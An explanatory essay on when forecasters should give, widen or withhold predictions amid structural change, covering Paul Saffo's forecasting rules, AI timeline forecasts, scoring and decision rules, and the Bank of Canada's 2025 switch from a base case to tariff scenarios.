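# Whether forecasters should withhold firm predictions during rapid technological change

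## What does it mean to withhold a firm prediction?

Technology forecasters disagree about whether to name dates while a field is changing quickly. Some advise watching for early signs of an event instead of predicting when it will happen. This advice could also apply to recessions or earthquakes, but artificial intelligence has made it pressing. Current forecasts of when AI will transform the world range from the next few years to the middle of the century, and the measures people use to track AI are moving so fast that a forecast can look outdated within months.

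Paul Saffo, a Silicon Valley forecaster who worked for many years at the Institute for the Future, turned the advice into a rule: "Know when not to make a forecast." It is the last of six rules in his July 2007 *Harvard Business Review* article. The Long Now Foundation's *Six Rules for Effective Forecasting* lists all six, along with Saffo's statement that the goal of forecasting is to tell people what they need to know to act sensibly in the present. His reason for the rule, quoted in Treasury News Network's *Stanford University Professor’s tips on cash flow forecasting*, is that forecasting is fairly easy at some moments and impossible at others.

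Saffo's rule predates the article. He put it first in a talk that McGee (2005) took notes on in *Paul Saffo on rules for forecasting*. Saffo illustrated it by contrasting Apple's Knowledge Navigator, a concept video about an imagined digital assistant, with Doug Engelbart's filmed demonstration of his computer system in the 1960s. McGee guessed that Saffo was distinguishing a vision meant to inspire inventors from a real event that planners now have to allow for. If McGee is right, the rule has less to do with the speed of change than with whether anything has happened yet to forecast from.

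Saffo offers a "cone of uncertainty" in place of prediction. The cone is narrow at the present, or at a particular event, and widens with time because, as Saffo (2008) put it in *Embracing Uncertainty*, the next decade holds more surprises than next week. Nova (2007), in *Paul Saffo's tools and hints about forecast*, explains how to draw one. The forecaster first sets a generous breadth, to avoid ruling out hypotheses too early. Factors that could plausibly shape the outcome, such as a competing technology or a shift in what consumers want, go inside the cone. Wild cards, such as a war, go at the edge and mark the border between the very improbable and the impossible. Nova's account does not assign probabilities to the outcomes inside the cone.

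In SKMurphy's *Paul Saffo on Forecasting Innovation in Silicon Valley* (2007), a reviewer who attended Saffo's talk objects that the cone seems to unfold around a single trend, and would rather test several competing hypotheses against the evidence. That seems a fair worry where several technologies are competing, since a forecaster who draws one cone has already chosen which trend to draw it around.

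### Forecast often, or not at all?

Saffo has also given what sounds like the opposite advice. One rule from his January 2008 talk is "Assume you are wrong. And forecast often." In the 2007 article, as quoted by Nova, he tells readers to forecast often if they must forecast, but also to avoid making an immediate forecast. In a July 2008 blog post, reproduced in SKMurphy's *Paul Saffo*, he says he forces himself to make a tentative forecast before he has all the data, tears it apart, and uses what he learns to decide what to look for next. *Top 10 Paul Saffo Insights* (Kelley, 2009), a listener's notes on another talk, records his remark that uncertainty is sometimes so great that one shouldn't forecast at all.

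Most of this fits together if a working forecast is different from an announced one. The tentative forecast is a private tool that nobody else acts on, and the rule about when to hold back would then concern what a forecaster tells clients. This is an interpretation, though, and one of Saffo's own reasons for holding back is of a different kind. In the passage that Nova quotes, he says more indicators will turn up "sooner than you think", which is a claim about how much is lost by waiting. This reason works if waiting does little harm and the new evidence comes before the decision has to be made, but it does not help someone who has to decide first.

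### Four terms

**Transformative AI** means AI that changes civilisation on a large scale, for example by doubling the pace of technological progress. The term comes from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky 2016) defined it as AI that brings about a transition comparable to or larger than the agricultural or industrial revolution. *What Open Philanthropy means by “transformative AI”* (Muehlhauser 2019) reported that most people who encountered this definition misunderstood it. One source of confusion is that the definition concerns AI's effects, while the related term artificial general intelligence (AGI) describes what a system can do, as LessWrong's *Transformative AI* points out. A forecaster could expect AGI in one decade and transformative effects in the next, so two people who name different years may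 not disagree.

**AI timelines** are forecasts of when we will reach transformative AI or some similar threshold. The philosopher Toby Ord uses the phrase this way in *Broad Timelines*, a March 2026 Forethought essay.

**Structural change** is a shift in the relations that produced past data, so that patterns fitted to those data stop holding. Suppose that for years every tenfold increase in the computing power behind a model has raised its test scores by about the same amount. If computing power grows faster and scores rise with it as before, change is rapid but the structure is intact, and the old pattern still gives good forecasts. If a new training method breaks the link between computing power and scores, the structure has changed. People who say that a field is "changing too fast to predict" often confuse rapid change with structural change, but only structural change undermines the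 fitted pattern. Structural change can be hard to foresee. In *Why does nobody see new technology coming?*, Ridley recalls sitting on the House of Lords committee that reported on AI in 2018, four years before ChatGPT. The committee's report does not contain the phrase "large language model".

A **leading indicator** is a quantity we can observe now that tends to change before the event being forecast. Saffo calls it a "prodrome", the medical term for an early symptom. In a 2008 talk, he gave the example of the DARPA Grand Challenge, a desert race for robot cars that no car finished in 2004 and five finished in 2005. He took that as a sign that the technology had reached a turning point. The results were good evidence that the technology was improving, but they didn't show when robot cars would be driving on ordinary roads.

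### Degrees of commitment

A forecaster can take several positions between naming a year and saying nothing. Suppose a government asks an adviser in late 2026 when transformative AI will arrive. She could answer in any of the following ways (the numbers are invented).

| Form of answer | What the adviser says |
|---|---|
| Firm prediction | "It will arrive in 2037." |
| Point forecast | "My median is 2037." |
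| Distribution over dates | "16% by the end of 2030; 30% in 2031–2035; 20% in 2036–2045; 22% in 2046–2100; 12% later or never." |
| Imprecise probability | "Somewhere between 5% and 30% by the end of 2030. I can't narrow it further." |
| Unweighted scenarios | "Here are three futures to plan for: arrival in 2029, arrival in 2037, no arrival this century." |
| Abstention | "I don't give dates for this." |

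A firm prediction is a claim that an event will happen by a named date, or that a quantity will take a named value, with no stated range of uncertainty. In Educom Review's *Paul Saffo Interview* (1998), Saffo called prediction "logically impossible" because many futures are possible at any moment. In Adler's *InfoWorld Futures Project Interview* (1997), he argued that predicting assumes the future is already written, whereas forecasting assumes that people can still influence the outcome. He has kept to this distinction, which opens the National Academies' short profile *Paul Saffo* (2026). But the case against naming a year doesn't depend on whether the future is already determined. Someone who says that it will rain tomorrow may well be right, but an adviser who says that a technology will arrive in 2037 is expressing more confidence than the evidence supports.

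The median is the date by which she thinks arrival is as likely as not. If she spreads each probability evenly over its period, the total reaches 46% by the end of 2035 and, with 2% for each of the next two years, 50% by the end of 2037. She therefore considers 2037 less likely than any year from 2031 to 2035, each of which gets 6%. A journalist who reports her median as "expert says 2037" attributes to her a claim that she considers 98% likely to be false.

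A median also hides the spread. A second adviser could have the same median of 2037 but put only 2% on arrival by the end of 2030, where the first puts 16%. A government deciding whether to have safeguards working by 2030 needs those probabilities.

An adviser who gives an imprecise probability goes further and declines to settle on one number, because she thinks the evidence does not support one number over the others. Whether this matters depends on the decision. For example, a safeguard might cost £1 billion, prevent £10 billion of damage if transformative AI arrives by the end of 2030, and be worthless otherwise. On average it pays for itself if the probability of arrival is above 10%. If the adviser gives a probability of 16%, the government should buy it. If she gives a range of 5% to 30%, the range does not settle whether to buy it, because the threshold falls inside the range. If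 the same safeguard would prevent £50 billion of damage, the threshold drops to 2%, which is below the whole range, so the government should buy it even without a single number.

Forecasters sometimes give only one end of a range. Open Philanthropy, in its list of staff writings on AI, describes Karnofsky's 2016 piece as arguing for a greater than 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036, which gives a lower bound but no upper bound. Someone who states only a lower bound may still have a more precise probability in mind. A lower bound can be enough for a grantmaker deciding whether to enter a field at all.

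Forecasters can leave out probabilities by offering scenarios, which are detailed possible futures used for planning, with no claim that any one is the likeliest. A government might use a set of three to check whether its plans would work in each. Choosing the scenarios still requires a judgement about what is plausible, and readers may assume that each of the three is equally likely. Presenting a single example future is riskier. The futurist Jamais Cascio, who prefers to offer several, observed in 2011 that some audiences take a single example for the "real prediction" however carefully the speaker hedges it, while others conclude from the hedging that the speaker doesn't know the subject.

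Abstention is a deliberate choice not to forecast, and it has its own downsides. In the 1997 interview, Saffo pointed out that a house buyer who picks a fixed-rate mortgage over an adjustable one is making a forecast about the American economy, usually without realising it. Similarly, a ministry that hears "I don't give dates" from an adviser and signs a twenty-year plan with no mention of transformative AI is acting as though early arrival were improbable. The adviser avoids being wrong in public, but the ministry still has to bet on when transformative AI will arrive.

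### What people are refusing when they refuse to predict

All six answers concern the date, and a forecaster can withhold the date while committing firmly to something else. With his favourite maxim, "never mistake a clear view for a short distance", Saffo advises forecasters to be confident about what will happen, if the evidence allows, but wary about when. He also advises them to say which parts of a forecast are uncertain. In the Educom Review interview, he gives the example of pundits who, in 1986 and 1987, correctly expected a future built on hypertext, meaning text with links. They also expected it to come on CD-ROMs, but it came through the World Wide Web.

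"Don't predict" can mean giving up any of several things, and much of the disagreement over it comes from people having different ones in mind. Saffo's own practice spans much of the table. The cone is closest to a set of scenarios, the tentative forecasts that he tears apart may be definite, and the remark from 2009 recommends abstention. In an essay on AI and human life, Saffo (2025) calls it "futile" to anticipate outcomes with any precision, because the most important causes have yet to occur. He then writes that an AI-generated performer will win Best Supporting Actor at the 2035 Academy Awards, and that Apple's Knowledge Navigator, the concept video from his 2005 talk, will become real before 2035. He calls these "speculative probes" and warns that parts are deliberately misleading. They are scenarios worded as firm predictions, and anyone who read one of those sentences on its own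 would take it for a firm prediction.

The philosopher Carissa Véliz questions predictions about the odds of an AI catastrophe, rather than its date. The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) quotes her view that such predictions are "all over the place because we are clueless". The evidence is that nine forecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe killing most of humanity by 2200 at 30.5%, while a study of 89 superforecasters (people with unusually good records) and other experts put AI-caused extinction by 2100 at 0.38%. Part of the gap arises because the two groups answered different questions over different periods. Véliz thinks the superforecasters are probably nearer the truth, which is itself a probability judgement, though one without a number.

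Newspaper headlines add to the confusion by treating everything as if it belonged in the top row of the table. UCSF NeuroAI Lab's *Radically unpredictable times* (2025) sets side by side two seemingly contradictory headlines from the *New York Times*, published a day apart in May 2025. One reported a forecast of total AI domination for 2027, and the other explained why AGI was unlikely any time soon. The adviser above, who puts about 4% on each year up to 2030, could agree that early arrival is unlikely and still want the government to prepare for it.

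Ord argues for a broad distribution of possible dates. He denies that anyone can pin down when transformative AI will arrive, but in an interview with Rob Wiblin, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), he still says it is likely a decade away. He also thinks it is a mistake to treat "we don't know" as permission to carry on as usual. Ord does not recommend abstaining from prediction, so the objection that governments can't plan around a refusal to predict does not apply to his position.

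## When does a forecaster do better by not predicting?

Saffo's rule assumes that forecasters can recognise when forecasting stops working. Economists can explain fairly precisely why forecasts fail after a structural change, and their explanation supports withholding forecasts less than one might expect. Forecasters should usually start by adjusting the forecast.

Suppose a café sells 100 lunches a day on average, with random shocks of about 10 lunches. A slow day tends to be followed by a less slow one, so the owner forecasts each day's sales as halfway between yesterday's figure and 100. This is the best rule she could use, and it typically misses by about 10 lunches. Then a nearby office closes and average sales fall to 70. On a typical day she now prepares 85 lunches, halfway between yesterday's 70 and 100. That is 15 too many, and she will keep making the same mistake until she changes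 the 100 in her rule.

Econometricians call this a location shift, meaning that the average around which a series moves jumps to a new level. Like the owner's rule, many economic models pull each forecast back towards a long-run equilibrium. Michael Clements and David Hendry showed in the late 1990s that such models are not robust to an abrupt change in the equilibrium, according to Andrew Martinez in *Forecasting* (2020), a long survey of the field. The models keep pulling forecasts towards the old level. Other changes do less harm. If the café's sales had become more erratic but still averaged 100, the owner's errors would have grown, but she would have made too few lunches about as often as too many.

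She could instead forecast that today's sales will equal yesterday's. Before the office closed, this rule's typical error would have been 11.5 lunches, slightly worse than her old rule's 10. Once sales have settled at the new level, its typical error is still 11.5, while the error of the old rule, which was exactly right a month earlier, has risen to 18. *Imperfect Knowledge, Unpredictability* reports more generally that when distributions shift, forecasting methods that don't model causes can outperform a model that correctly captured the causes in the earlier data.

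Forecasters can adapt quickly after a break by adding their recent average error back into the next forecast, forecasting changes instead of levels, or re-estimating the equilibrium. Lucas (1976), in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, noted that economic forecasters already did the first of these. He credited the practice with making the Wharton model's actual forecasts better than those from its published equations. These methods make forecasts somewhat less accurate in calm periods, because they react to noise as well as to real shifts, but they prevent a long run of errors in the same direction after a break.

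How much a break reduces a forecast's accuracy also depends on when it happened and how much history the method uses. *SynForecast* (2026) tested this by generating 300 artificial monthly series, then copying each one with a single jump in level added. Three methods forecast the last 18 months of each version. A method that repeats the last year's values became less accurate only if the jump fell within that year. A neural network given only the previous 18 months was almost unaffected by older jumps but did badly with recent ones. A third method, which fitted the whole history, was slightly less accurate after any jump at least six months old. The test used clean, one-off jumps, so it probably overstates how well all three methods handle breaks, but it suggests that a break can stop mattering fairly soon after it happens.

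Some relations still hold during an upheaval. In the recession of 2008–09, standard models fitted to British data from before 2008 made large errors in forecasting GDP growth, and versions adjusted for their recent errors did much better. But a model based on the gap between real interest rates and growth predicted unemployment well, and adjusting it for recent errors made it no better. Unemployment rose only from 5.5% to 8%, although GDP fell by about 6%. Someone who had stopped forecasting the British economy because the times were too unusual would have lost the good unemployment forecasts as well as the poor GDP forecasts.

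A forecaster can also check whether her method has stopped working. *Testing for a Forecast Accuracy Breakdown under Long Memory* (2024) defines a forecast breakdown as a decline in a model's performance on new data relative to the data used to fit it. Tests for breakdowns use the forecast errors rather than the model's internal workings, so they can be used even if the model was never quite right. However, the forecaster must wait for some forecasts to fail before the tests can detect a breakdown. The tests can also falsely indicate a break in a series in which shocks fade very slowly.

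### When people change their behaviour

The café owner's forecast did not cause the office to close. In economics, however, relationships between variables often stop holding because people respond to the policy that the forecast was meant to inform, an argument known as the Lucas critique.

Lucas's best-known example is the apparent trade-off between inflation and output. In his model, firms produce more than usual only when prices rise faster than they expected:

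output = normal output + *k* × (actual inflation − expected inflation)

Suppose people expect 2% inflation for many years. An economist looking at the data will see output rise by a fixed amount for each extra point of inflation, and may advise the government to accept 6% inflation in exchange for more output. But if inflation stays at 6%, people come to expect 6%, the gap between actual and expected inflation closes, and output returns to normal. The economist's data were accurate, but the relation held only while people expected 2%.

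Lucas wrote that his conclusion was "of only occasional significance" for short-term forecasts, though fundamental for comparing policies. People usually adapt slowly, so a forecaster who keeps re-estimating her model can do well over the next few quarters. But if the model's parameters drift at random, the errors accumulate as she forecasts further ahead. Lucas pointed out that small errors in the short run are consistent with unlimited uncertainty in the long run. A model's good record at forecasting the next quarter is therefore weak evidence that it can forecast twenty years ahead.

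There are exceptions even in the short run. If a government announces a temporary income tax surcharge, people will expect their income to recover, so they will immediately spend a larger share of what they have left. Lucas was more hopeful about predicting the effects of changes that a government makes by a clear, publicly understood rule, because outside observers then have some idea of what people are responding to.

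### Can you always give a probability?

Someone who accepts all this might still doubt that every event has a probability worth stating. Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, distinguished three situations. In a game of dice, you can calculate the chances from general principles. An insurer can't do that for house fires, but can count how often similar houses have burned down. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge his factory can't do either and has to rely on an estimate, because his situation is too unlike any other for past cases to be of much use. Economists usually call the first two situations "risk" and the third "uncertainty".

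Knight thought it was misleading to speak of an objective probability that such an estimate is correct. But he insisted that people in the manufacturer's position do form a probability, judge how far to trust it, and act on both. He added that when the cases are too different to compare, you can check someone's judgement by how often they have been right before. So it would be odd to cite Knight in support of giving no estimates at all. LeRoy and Singell (1987), in *Knight on Risk and Uncertainty*, go further and argue that economists have misread him. In their view, Knight accepted that people act as if they have subjective probabilities, and he used "uncertainty" to mean situations in which insurance markets collapse.

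Bayesians treat a probability as a degree of belief, which a person can have about a unique event as easily as about a coin toss. Their standard argument comes from the philosopher Frank Ramsey. Suppose you would pay 60p for a ticket worth £1 if it rains tomorrow, and also 60p for a ticket worth £1 if it doesn't. Someone can sell you both for £1.20, and you'll get back £1 whatever the weather. A set of bets like this, which guarantees a loss, is called a Dutch book. If you have to take either side of any bet at the prices you name, you can be sure of avoiding a Dutch book only if those prices obey the laws of probability.

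*Radical Uncertainty*, an article published by SUERF, a European forum on money and finance, states that "Rational people do not bet on most things." Many people expected a pandemic of some kind before Covid-19, but the article describes it as meaningless to ask for the probability that one would break out in Wuhan in December 2019.

This reply weakens Ramsey's argument. A person who would pay up to 10p for the rain ticket, and would sell one only for 50p or more, can decline every price in between, and nobody can make a Dutch book against her. Her belief is an imprecise probability of 10% to 50%. But a health ministry deciding in 2019 how many masks to store couldn't decline the bet, and it didn't need a probability for a particular city or month.

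The Bayesian approach has more trouble when nobody can list the possible outcomes. *Presbyter takes Knight* considers an insurer facing unprecedented structural changes in liability claims. It finds that Bayesian methods can still produce forecasts and decisions, and fail only when there is a problem with the sample space, the set of outcomes to which the probabilities apply. You can add "something else" to the list and give it 20%, but you still won't know what to prepare for.

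### What does overconfidence cost?

To compare a bad forecast with no forecast, we need a way to score forecasts. Brier (1950), at the US Weather Bureau, proposed the usual one for probabilities in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, trying to settle a dispute of more than fifty years over how to grade weather forecasts. For a yes-or-no event, the modern form of the Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A 90% forecast scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. The forecaster averages her scores over many forecasts, and lower is better.

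Imagine a type of event that used to happen 90% of the time. After a structural break it happens 60% of the time, but the old model still gives 90%. The model's expected score is

0.6 × (1 − 0.9)² + 0.4 × (0 − 0.9)² = 0.006 + 0.324 = 0.33

Someone who knows nothing and always says 50% scores 0.25, which is better than the old model does here. A forecaster who has noticed the break and says 60% scores 0.24. In general, if the true frequency is *p* and the forecast is *f*, the expected score is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*f* − *p*)². No forecaster can avoid the first term, and the second is the penalty for being wrong about the frequency.

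A forecaster often doesn't know whether there has been a break. The last column of the table below assumes she thinks a break is as likely as not.

| Forecast | No break (true frequency 90%) | Break (true frequency 60%) | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| 75% | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| 60% | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

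Her best forecast is 75%, halfway between the two frequencies. Suspecting a break is enough reason to lower her confidence, but not to drop all the way to 50%. The firm prediction, "it will happen", is in the top row and has the worst score in the table after a break. Even on average, it does no better than a forecast of 50%, which requires no knowledge. Brown's *Verification of Precipitation Forecasts* quotes the meteorologist Allan Murphy, who similarly complained that ignoring uncertainty in weather forecasts generally causes "the largest possible reduction in quality and value".

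An honest 60% forecast beats a constant 50% by only 0.01 on the Brier score, so it may not be worth the trouble. The Brier score can't be used to decide this, because it assigns no score to a withheld forecast.

### The price of silence

Pattern-recognition machines sort inputs such as printed characters into categories. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, Chow (1970) derived the best rule for a machine that is allowed to refuse. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* restates the rule as abstaining when the expected loss from answering exceeds the loss from abstaining. If a misrouted letter costs the post office £1 and having a clerk read the address costs 10p, the machine should pass on any letter that it has more than a 10% chance of misreading.

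The same rule works with Brier scores. Suppose that abstaining counts as a score of 0.20. A forecaster whose honest probability is 80% expects to score 0.16, so she should answer. At 60% she expects 0.24, so she should abstain. She should abstain whenever her probability is between about 28% and 72%. If abstaining counts as 0.25 or more, she should never abstain, because an honest forecaster never expects to do worse than 0.25.

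A structural break seriously weakens Chow's rule, because the rule relies on the forecaster's own probabilities. The old model in the example assigns a probability of 90%, which implies an expected score of 0.09, so it gives a confident answer, but its real expected score is 0.33. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each category, which did better on remote-sensing images. A forecaster facing a unique event has no comparable labelled data for tuning thresholds, so she can only correct her confidence before she applies the rule. After a break, that means lowering her confidence first and then deciding whether to withhold the forecast.

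The harm from abstaining also depends on who answers instead. When the sorting machine rejects a letter, a clerk who reads better than the machine takes over, but a question that a forecaster declines usually goes to somebody who knows less. If her client will fall back on the old model's 90% forecast, abstaining leads to a penalty of 0.33, and even her unimpressive 60% is an improvement.

### How precise does the answer need to be?

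Brier scores weight errors of the same size equally, but the person using the forecast usually cares about only one question, such as whether to build a flood barrier. Meteorologists call this the cost-loss problem. If protection costs *C* and would prevent a loss of *L*, it pays on average when the probability of the event is greater than *C*/*L*. The government weighing a £1 billion safeguard was applying the same rule. The rule applies when the user cares about average losses. A town that a flood would bankrupt should include more than the repair bill in *L*.

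Suppose building work upstream has made a river's flood records unreliable, and a hydrologist can say only that the chance of a serious flood in the next decade is between 10% and 50%. Suspecting such a break in the data can itself lead to a range like this. For yes-or-no outcomes, *Robust Forecasting* (2020) allows for breaks by letting the distribution of unobserved shocks vary within set limits. The range of probabilities widens as the forecaster allows for a larger break.

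A flood would cause £10 million of damage, all of which a barrier would prevent. If the barrier costs £500,000, it is worth buying when the chance of a flood is above 5%. The hydrologist's whole range is above that, so the town should buy it. If the barrier costs £3 million, the threshold is 30%, which falls inside the range. If the town builds and the true chance is 10%, it has spent £3 million to prevent an average loss of £1 million. If it doesn't build and the true chance is 50%, it has saved £3 million but accepted an average loss of £5 million. Either mistake costs £2 million, so even a town that only wants to limit its worst mistake has no basis for choosing. It needs evidence about whether the chance is above or below 30%.

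If the barrier cost £3 million, a hydrologist who refused to answer because she couldn't be precise would be no less helpful than one who gave the range, but if it cost £500,000, she would be withholding everything the town needed to know. Forecasters often don't know their users' thresholds, which vary from user to user, and that is a good reason to publish the range.

Management writers have reached a similar conclusion from the failure of business forecasts. *Forecasting and Uncertainty in the Economic and Business World* describes a dilemma for managers. If they accept that accurate forecasts are usually impossible, they can't tell whether their decisions are correct, but if they believe in accurate forecasts, they suffer from an illusion of control. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Why Forecasts Fail. What to Do Instead* recommends that managers prepare emergency plans for a variety of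 possibilities instead of precise plans based on predictions, and that they estimate their uncertainty and then widen the estimate. Emergency plans usually cost little compared with the losses they prevent, so they can be worth making even for unlikely events, and a rough probability is enough to justify them. But a company can't plan for every emergency, and choosing which ones to plan for still takes some kind of forecast.

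### When is it worth waiting?

The town with the £3 million barrier might prefer to wait for better evidence. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher used the development of natural land to show that waiting can have a value of its own when a decision is irreversible. You can put off building on a valley until next year, but you can't get the valley back once you've built on it. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied similar reasoning to business investment in their 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty*.

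For example, a company can build a factory for £100 million. The factory will be worth £180 million if demand turns out to be high and £60 million if it is low, and each is equally likely. Building now yields an average profit of £20 million. But the company will know the level of demand in a year, and the delay would cost it a tenth of its profit. If it waits, it will build only when demand is high, and will make £72 million half the time and nothing otherwise. That averages £36 million, so the company should wait, even though building now would be profitable.

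Waiting works here because the opportunity will still be there in a year. Floods are different because the warning may come too late to build anything. Suppose the chance of a flood is 40%, and the town will eventually learn for certain whether one is coming. Building the £3 million barrier now gains £1 million on average compared with never building (40% of £10 million, minus the cost). If the town waits and the warning comes in time, it spends the £3 million only when a flood is coming, and its average gain is £2.8 million. Waiting is better if the chance of a late warning is below 64%. With the £500,000 barrier, building now gains £3.5 million on average and waiting gains at most £3.8 million, so waiting is better only if the chance of a late warning is below 8%.

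The case for waiting is weakest when a cheap precaution could prevent a large loss. The town can save very little by delaying a £500,000 barrier, and it risks £10 million of damage. Irreversibility was a reason to wait in the case of the valley, but it is a reason to act early when the disaster is what can't be undone.

These arguments are about commitments, such as building a factory, which are usually harder to revise than a forecast. A forecaster can publish a probability of 40% now and 70% next year while her client puts off committing. The value of waiting is a reason for her to stay silent only if her client would treat the first number as final. Anyone who advises waiting, as Saffo does, is also predicting that useful evidence will arrive before it is too late to act.

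### Conditions that favour abstention

A forecaster has good reason to abstain, instead of giving a wide range, when one or more of these conditions hold:

- **Nobody can list the main possible outcomes.** Probabilities for the known ones would then leave out the events that matter most.
- **The range is too wide to affect any decision.** After a break, an honest range may fall on both sides of every threshold that her users care about. Some central banks faced a problem of this kind when they dropped their usual forecasts early in the Covid-19 pandemic.
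- **Her users have something better to fall back on.** Abstaining is cheap if the question goes to a better-informed forecaster or a method that has already adapted to the break, and expensive if it goes back to the old model.
- **Her users will treat whatever she says as firm.** If they would turn 60% into "it will happen", her forecast could do more harm than silence.
- **Better evidence will arrive in time, and waiting costs little.** Both parts have to be true, and the evidence has to come early enough for the precaution to work.

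## What happened when economists and earth scientists withheld predictions?

In early 2025 the Bank of Canada met two of the conditions for withholding a firm prediction. An honest range would have been too wide to be much use, and better evidence was likely to arrive within months. The bank normally builds its interest rate decisions around a base case, the projection of growth and inflation that its staff consider most likely. But in February and March the United States repeatedly threatened, imposed and suspended tariffs on Canadian goods. On 2 April it announced high tariffs on nearly all its other trading partners, and a week later it cut most of them back for 90 days.

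### Two scenarios instead of a forecast

The Bank of Canada (2025) dropped the base-case forecast from its April report and published two scenarios instead. In one, negotiators remove most of the new tariffs, but uncertainty about trade lasts until the end of 2026. In the other, a long global trade war breaks out. Governor Tiff Macklem told the press that point forecasts of growth and inflation were "of little use as a guide to anything" (Macklem and Rogers 2025).

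The table shows annual figures for both scenarios, and for the base cases that the bank published before and after them.

| | Growth 2025 | Growth 2026 | Growth 2027 | Inflation 2025 | Inflation 2026 | Inflation 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base case, January 2025 | 1.8% | 1.8% | – | 2.3% | 2.1% | – |
| Limited tariffs, April 2025 | 1.6% | 1.4% | 1.7% | 1.8% | 2.0% | 2.1% |
| Trade war, April 2025 | 0.8% | −0.2% | 1.6% | 2.0% | 2.7% | 2.0% |
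| Base case, October 2025 | 1.2% | 1.1% | 1.6% | 2.0% | 2.1% | 2.1% |

With limited tariffs, the economy stalls for one quarter and then grows moderately. In a trade war, it shrinks for a year, and inflation peaks at 3.1% in the second quarter of 2026.

The bank attached no probabilities to the scenarios, and Macklem warned that the two did not cover the full range of possible outcomes. They differed in what the United States might do, but not in how Canadians might respond. Both assumed, for example, that businesses would pass three-quarters of their tariff costs on to consumers within six quarters. The bank's models draw on data from 1991 onwards, which include tariffs about as large as those in the milder scenario but none close to those in the trade war. Its figures were therefore less reliable for the trade war, which would have done more damage.

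The bank kept forecasting where it could. Canada had just abolished its carbon tax on consumers, which would lower inflation by about 0.7 percentage points for a year whatever happened to trade, so Macklem forecast inflation of about 1.5% in April. He left the interest rate at 2.75%, after seven cuts in a row, and said the bank would be "less forward-looking than usual". The bank could wait because it sets the rate eight times a year and can correct a mistake within weeks.

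By July the risk of an all-out trade war had receded, but the Bank of Canada (2025) still declined to give a conventional forecast. It concentrated on a "current tariff scenario", which assumed that the tariffs in force or agreed on 27 July would be permanent. Growth in this scenario was about 1% in the second half of 2025 and rose to 1.8% in 2027, with inflation near 2%. *The path of US tariffs remains uncertain* (Bank of Canada 2025) describes two alternatives. If tariffs fell, growth would be about 2% in the second half of 2025. If they rose sharply, Canada would have a three-quarter recession, and inflation would peak just above 2.5%. The current tariff scenario was close to a forecast, since the bank compared it line by line with the January base case.

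The bank cut its rate to 2.5% in September without a base case. On 29 October it cut again, to 2.25%, and resumed publishing a single projection. It explained that the effects of American trade policy had become "somewhat clearer", according to Investment Executive's *Text of the Bank of Canada’s latest interest rate decision*. Tariffs had been in place for months by then, and other countries had shown how they would respond. Two weeks earlier, Macklem had said that the bank would need to be "humble" about its return to forecasting, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Bank of Canada will be ‘humble’ as it returns to economic forecasts* (2025).

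### Did the scenarios do better?

Whether Canada's economy did better or worse than in the Bank of Canada's two scenarios depends on the period. In the second quarter of 2025, GDP fell at an annual rate of 1.6%, worse than in either scenario, although tariffs were much lower than in the trade-war scenario. Yet growth for 2025 as a whole was 1.9%, according to the July 2026 tables in the Bank of Canada's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026). That was better than in either scenario and almost exactly the growth projected in the abandoned January base case.

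The annual figure is a poor test, though. It compares average output in 2025 with average output in 2024, so it partly reflects growth before the tariffs. The Bank of Canada's *Monetary Policy Report* (January 2026) explains that Statistics Canada later found the economy had been stronger going into 2025 than previously thought.

Growth from the first quarter of 2025 to the first quarter of 2026 is a fairer comparison. In the limited-tariff scenario, GDP stalls for a quarter and then grows at an annual rate of around 1.6%, ending about 1.2% higher. In the trade-war scenario, it ends about 1.2% lower. The January base case implied growth of nearly 2%. GDP fell by 0.1%, almost exactly halfway between the two scenarios.

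The scenarios served their purpose and clearly beat the old base case on this measure. But Macklem had said in April that trade policy was moving back towards the middle of the two scenarios. A reader who averaged them on that basis would have had an excellent point forecast, the kind of forecast he had just called useless. The bank therefore seems to have known more than it was willing to quantify, although the average was accurate partly by luck, because an unexpected fall in government spending caused some of the weakness in early 2026.

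The inflation figures show why scenarios shouldn't be judged by their numbers alone. Inflation was 3.0% in the second quarter of 2026, very close to the 3.1% in the bank's trade-war scenario, but there had been no global trade war. Inflation had risen largely because a conflict between the United States and Iran had pushed up the price of oil. The bank's two April scenarios varied trade policy, the risk that everyone was talking about, but both assumed that oil would stay at $60 to $70 a barrel.

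Some economists thought the bank had become too optimistic when it returned to a single projection. In a February memo, the C.D. Howe Institute (2026), a Canadian think tank, argued that a projection should balance the risks on each side, whereas the most important risks to this one were "overwhelmingly to the downside". So far the growth forecast has held up. In October 2025 the bank projected growth of 1.1% for 2026, and a year later it projected 1%, according to ABC Color's *El Banco de Canadá sube los tipos al 2,5 %* (2026). Its inflation forecast did much worse. The bank now expects inflation of about 3.5% at the end of 2026, and raised its interest rate to 2.5% in October.

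The bank has not gone back to scenarios, even though its reasons for using them have partly returned. In February, Macklem said in *Structural change* (2026) that uncertainty around the forecast had increased. In late August, Canadian and American negotiators failed to reach a trade deal, and both countries imposed new tariffs (The Canadian Press, *Sentiment improved, but new tariffs weigh on business outlook*, 2026). The bank appears to decide case by case when uncertainty is high enough to withhold a forecast, so it is hard for outsiders to tell what withholding one means.

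### The first months of Covid-19

In March 2020, the US Federal Reserve's policymakers skipped one of the four rounds of individual projections they publish each year. Their chair, Jerome Powell, said that the outlook depended on the spread of the coronavirus, which nobody could know, and that writing down forecasts would not have been useful.

When they resumed in June, their median projection was that GDP would fall by 6.5% over the year to the end of 2020 and that unemployment would then be 9.3%. According to early estimates, GDP fell by about 2.5%, and unemployment was below 7%. Waiting three months had given them much more data, but their projections were still far off.

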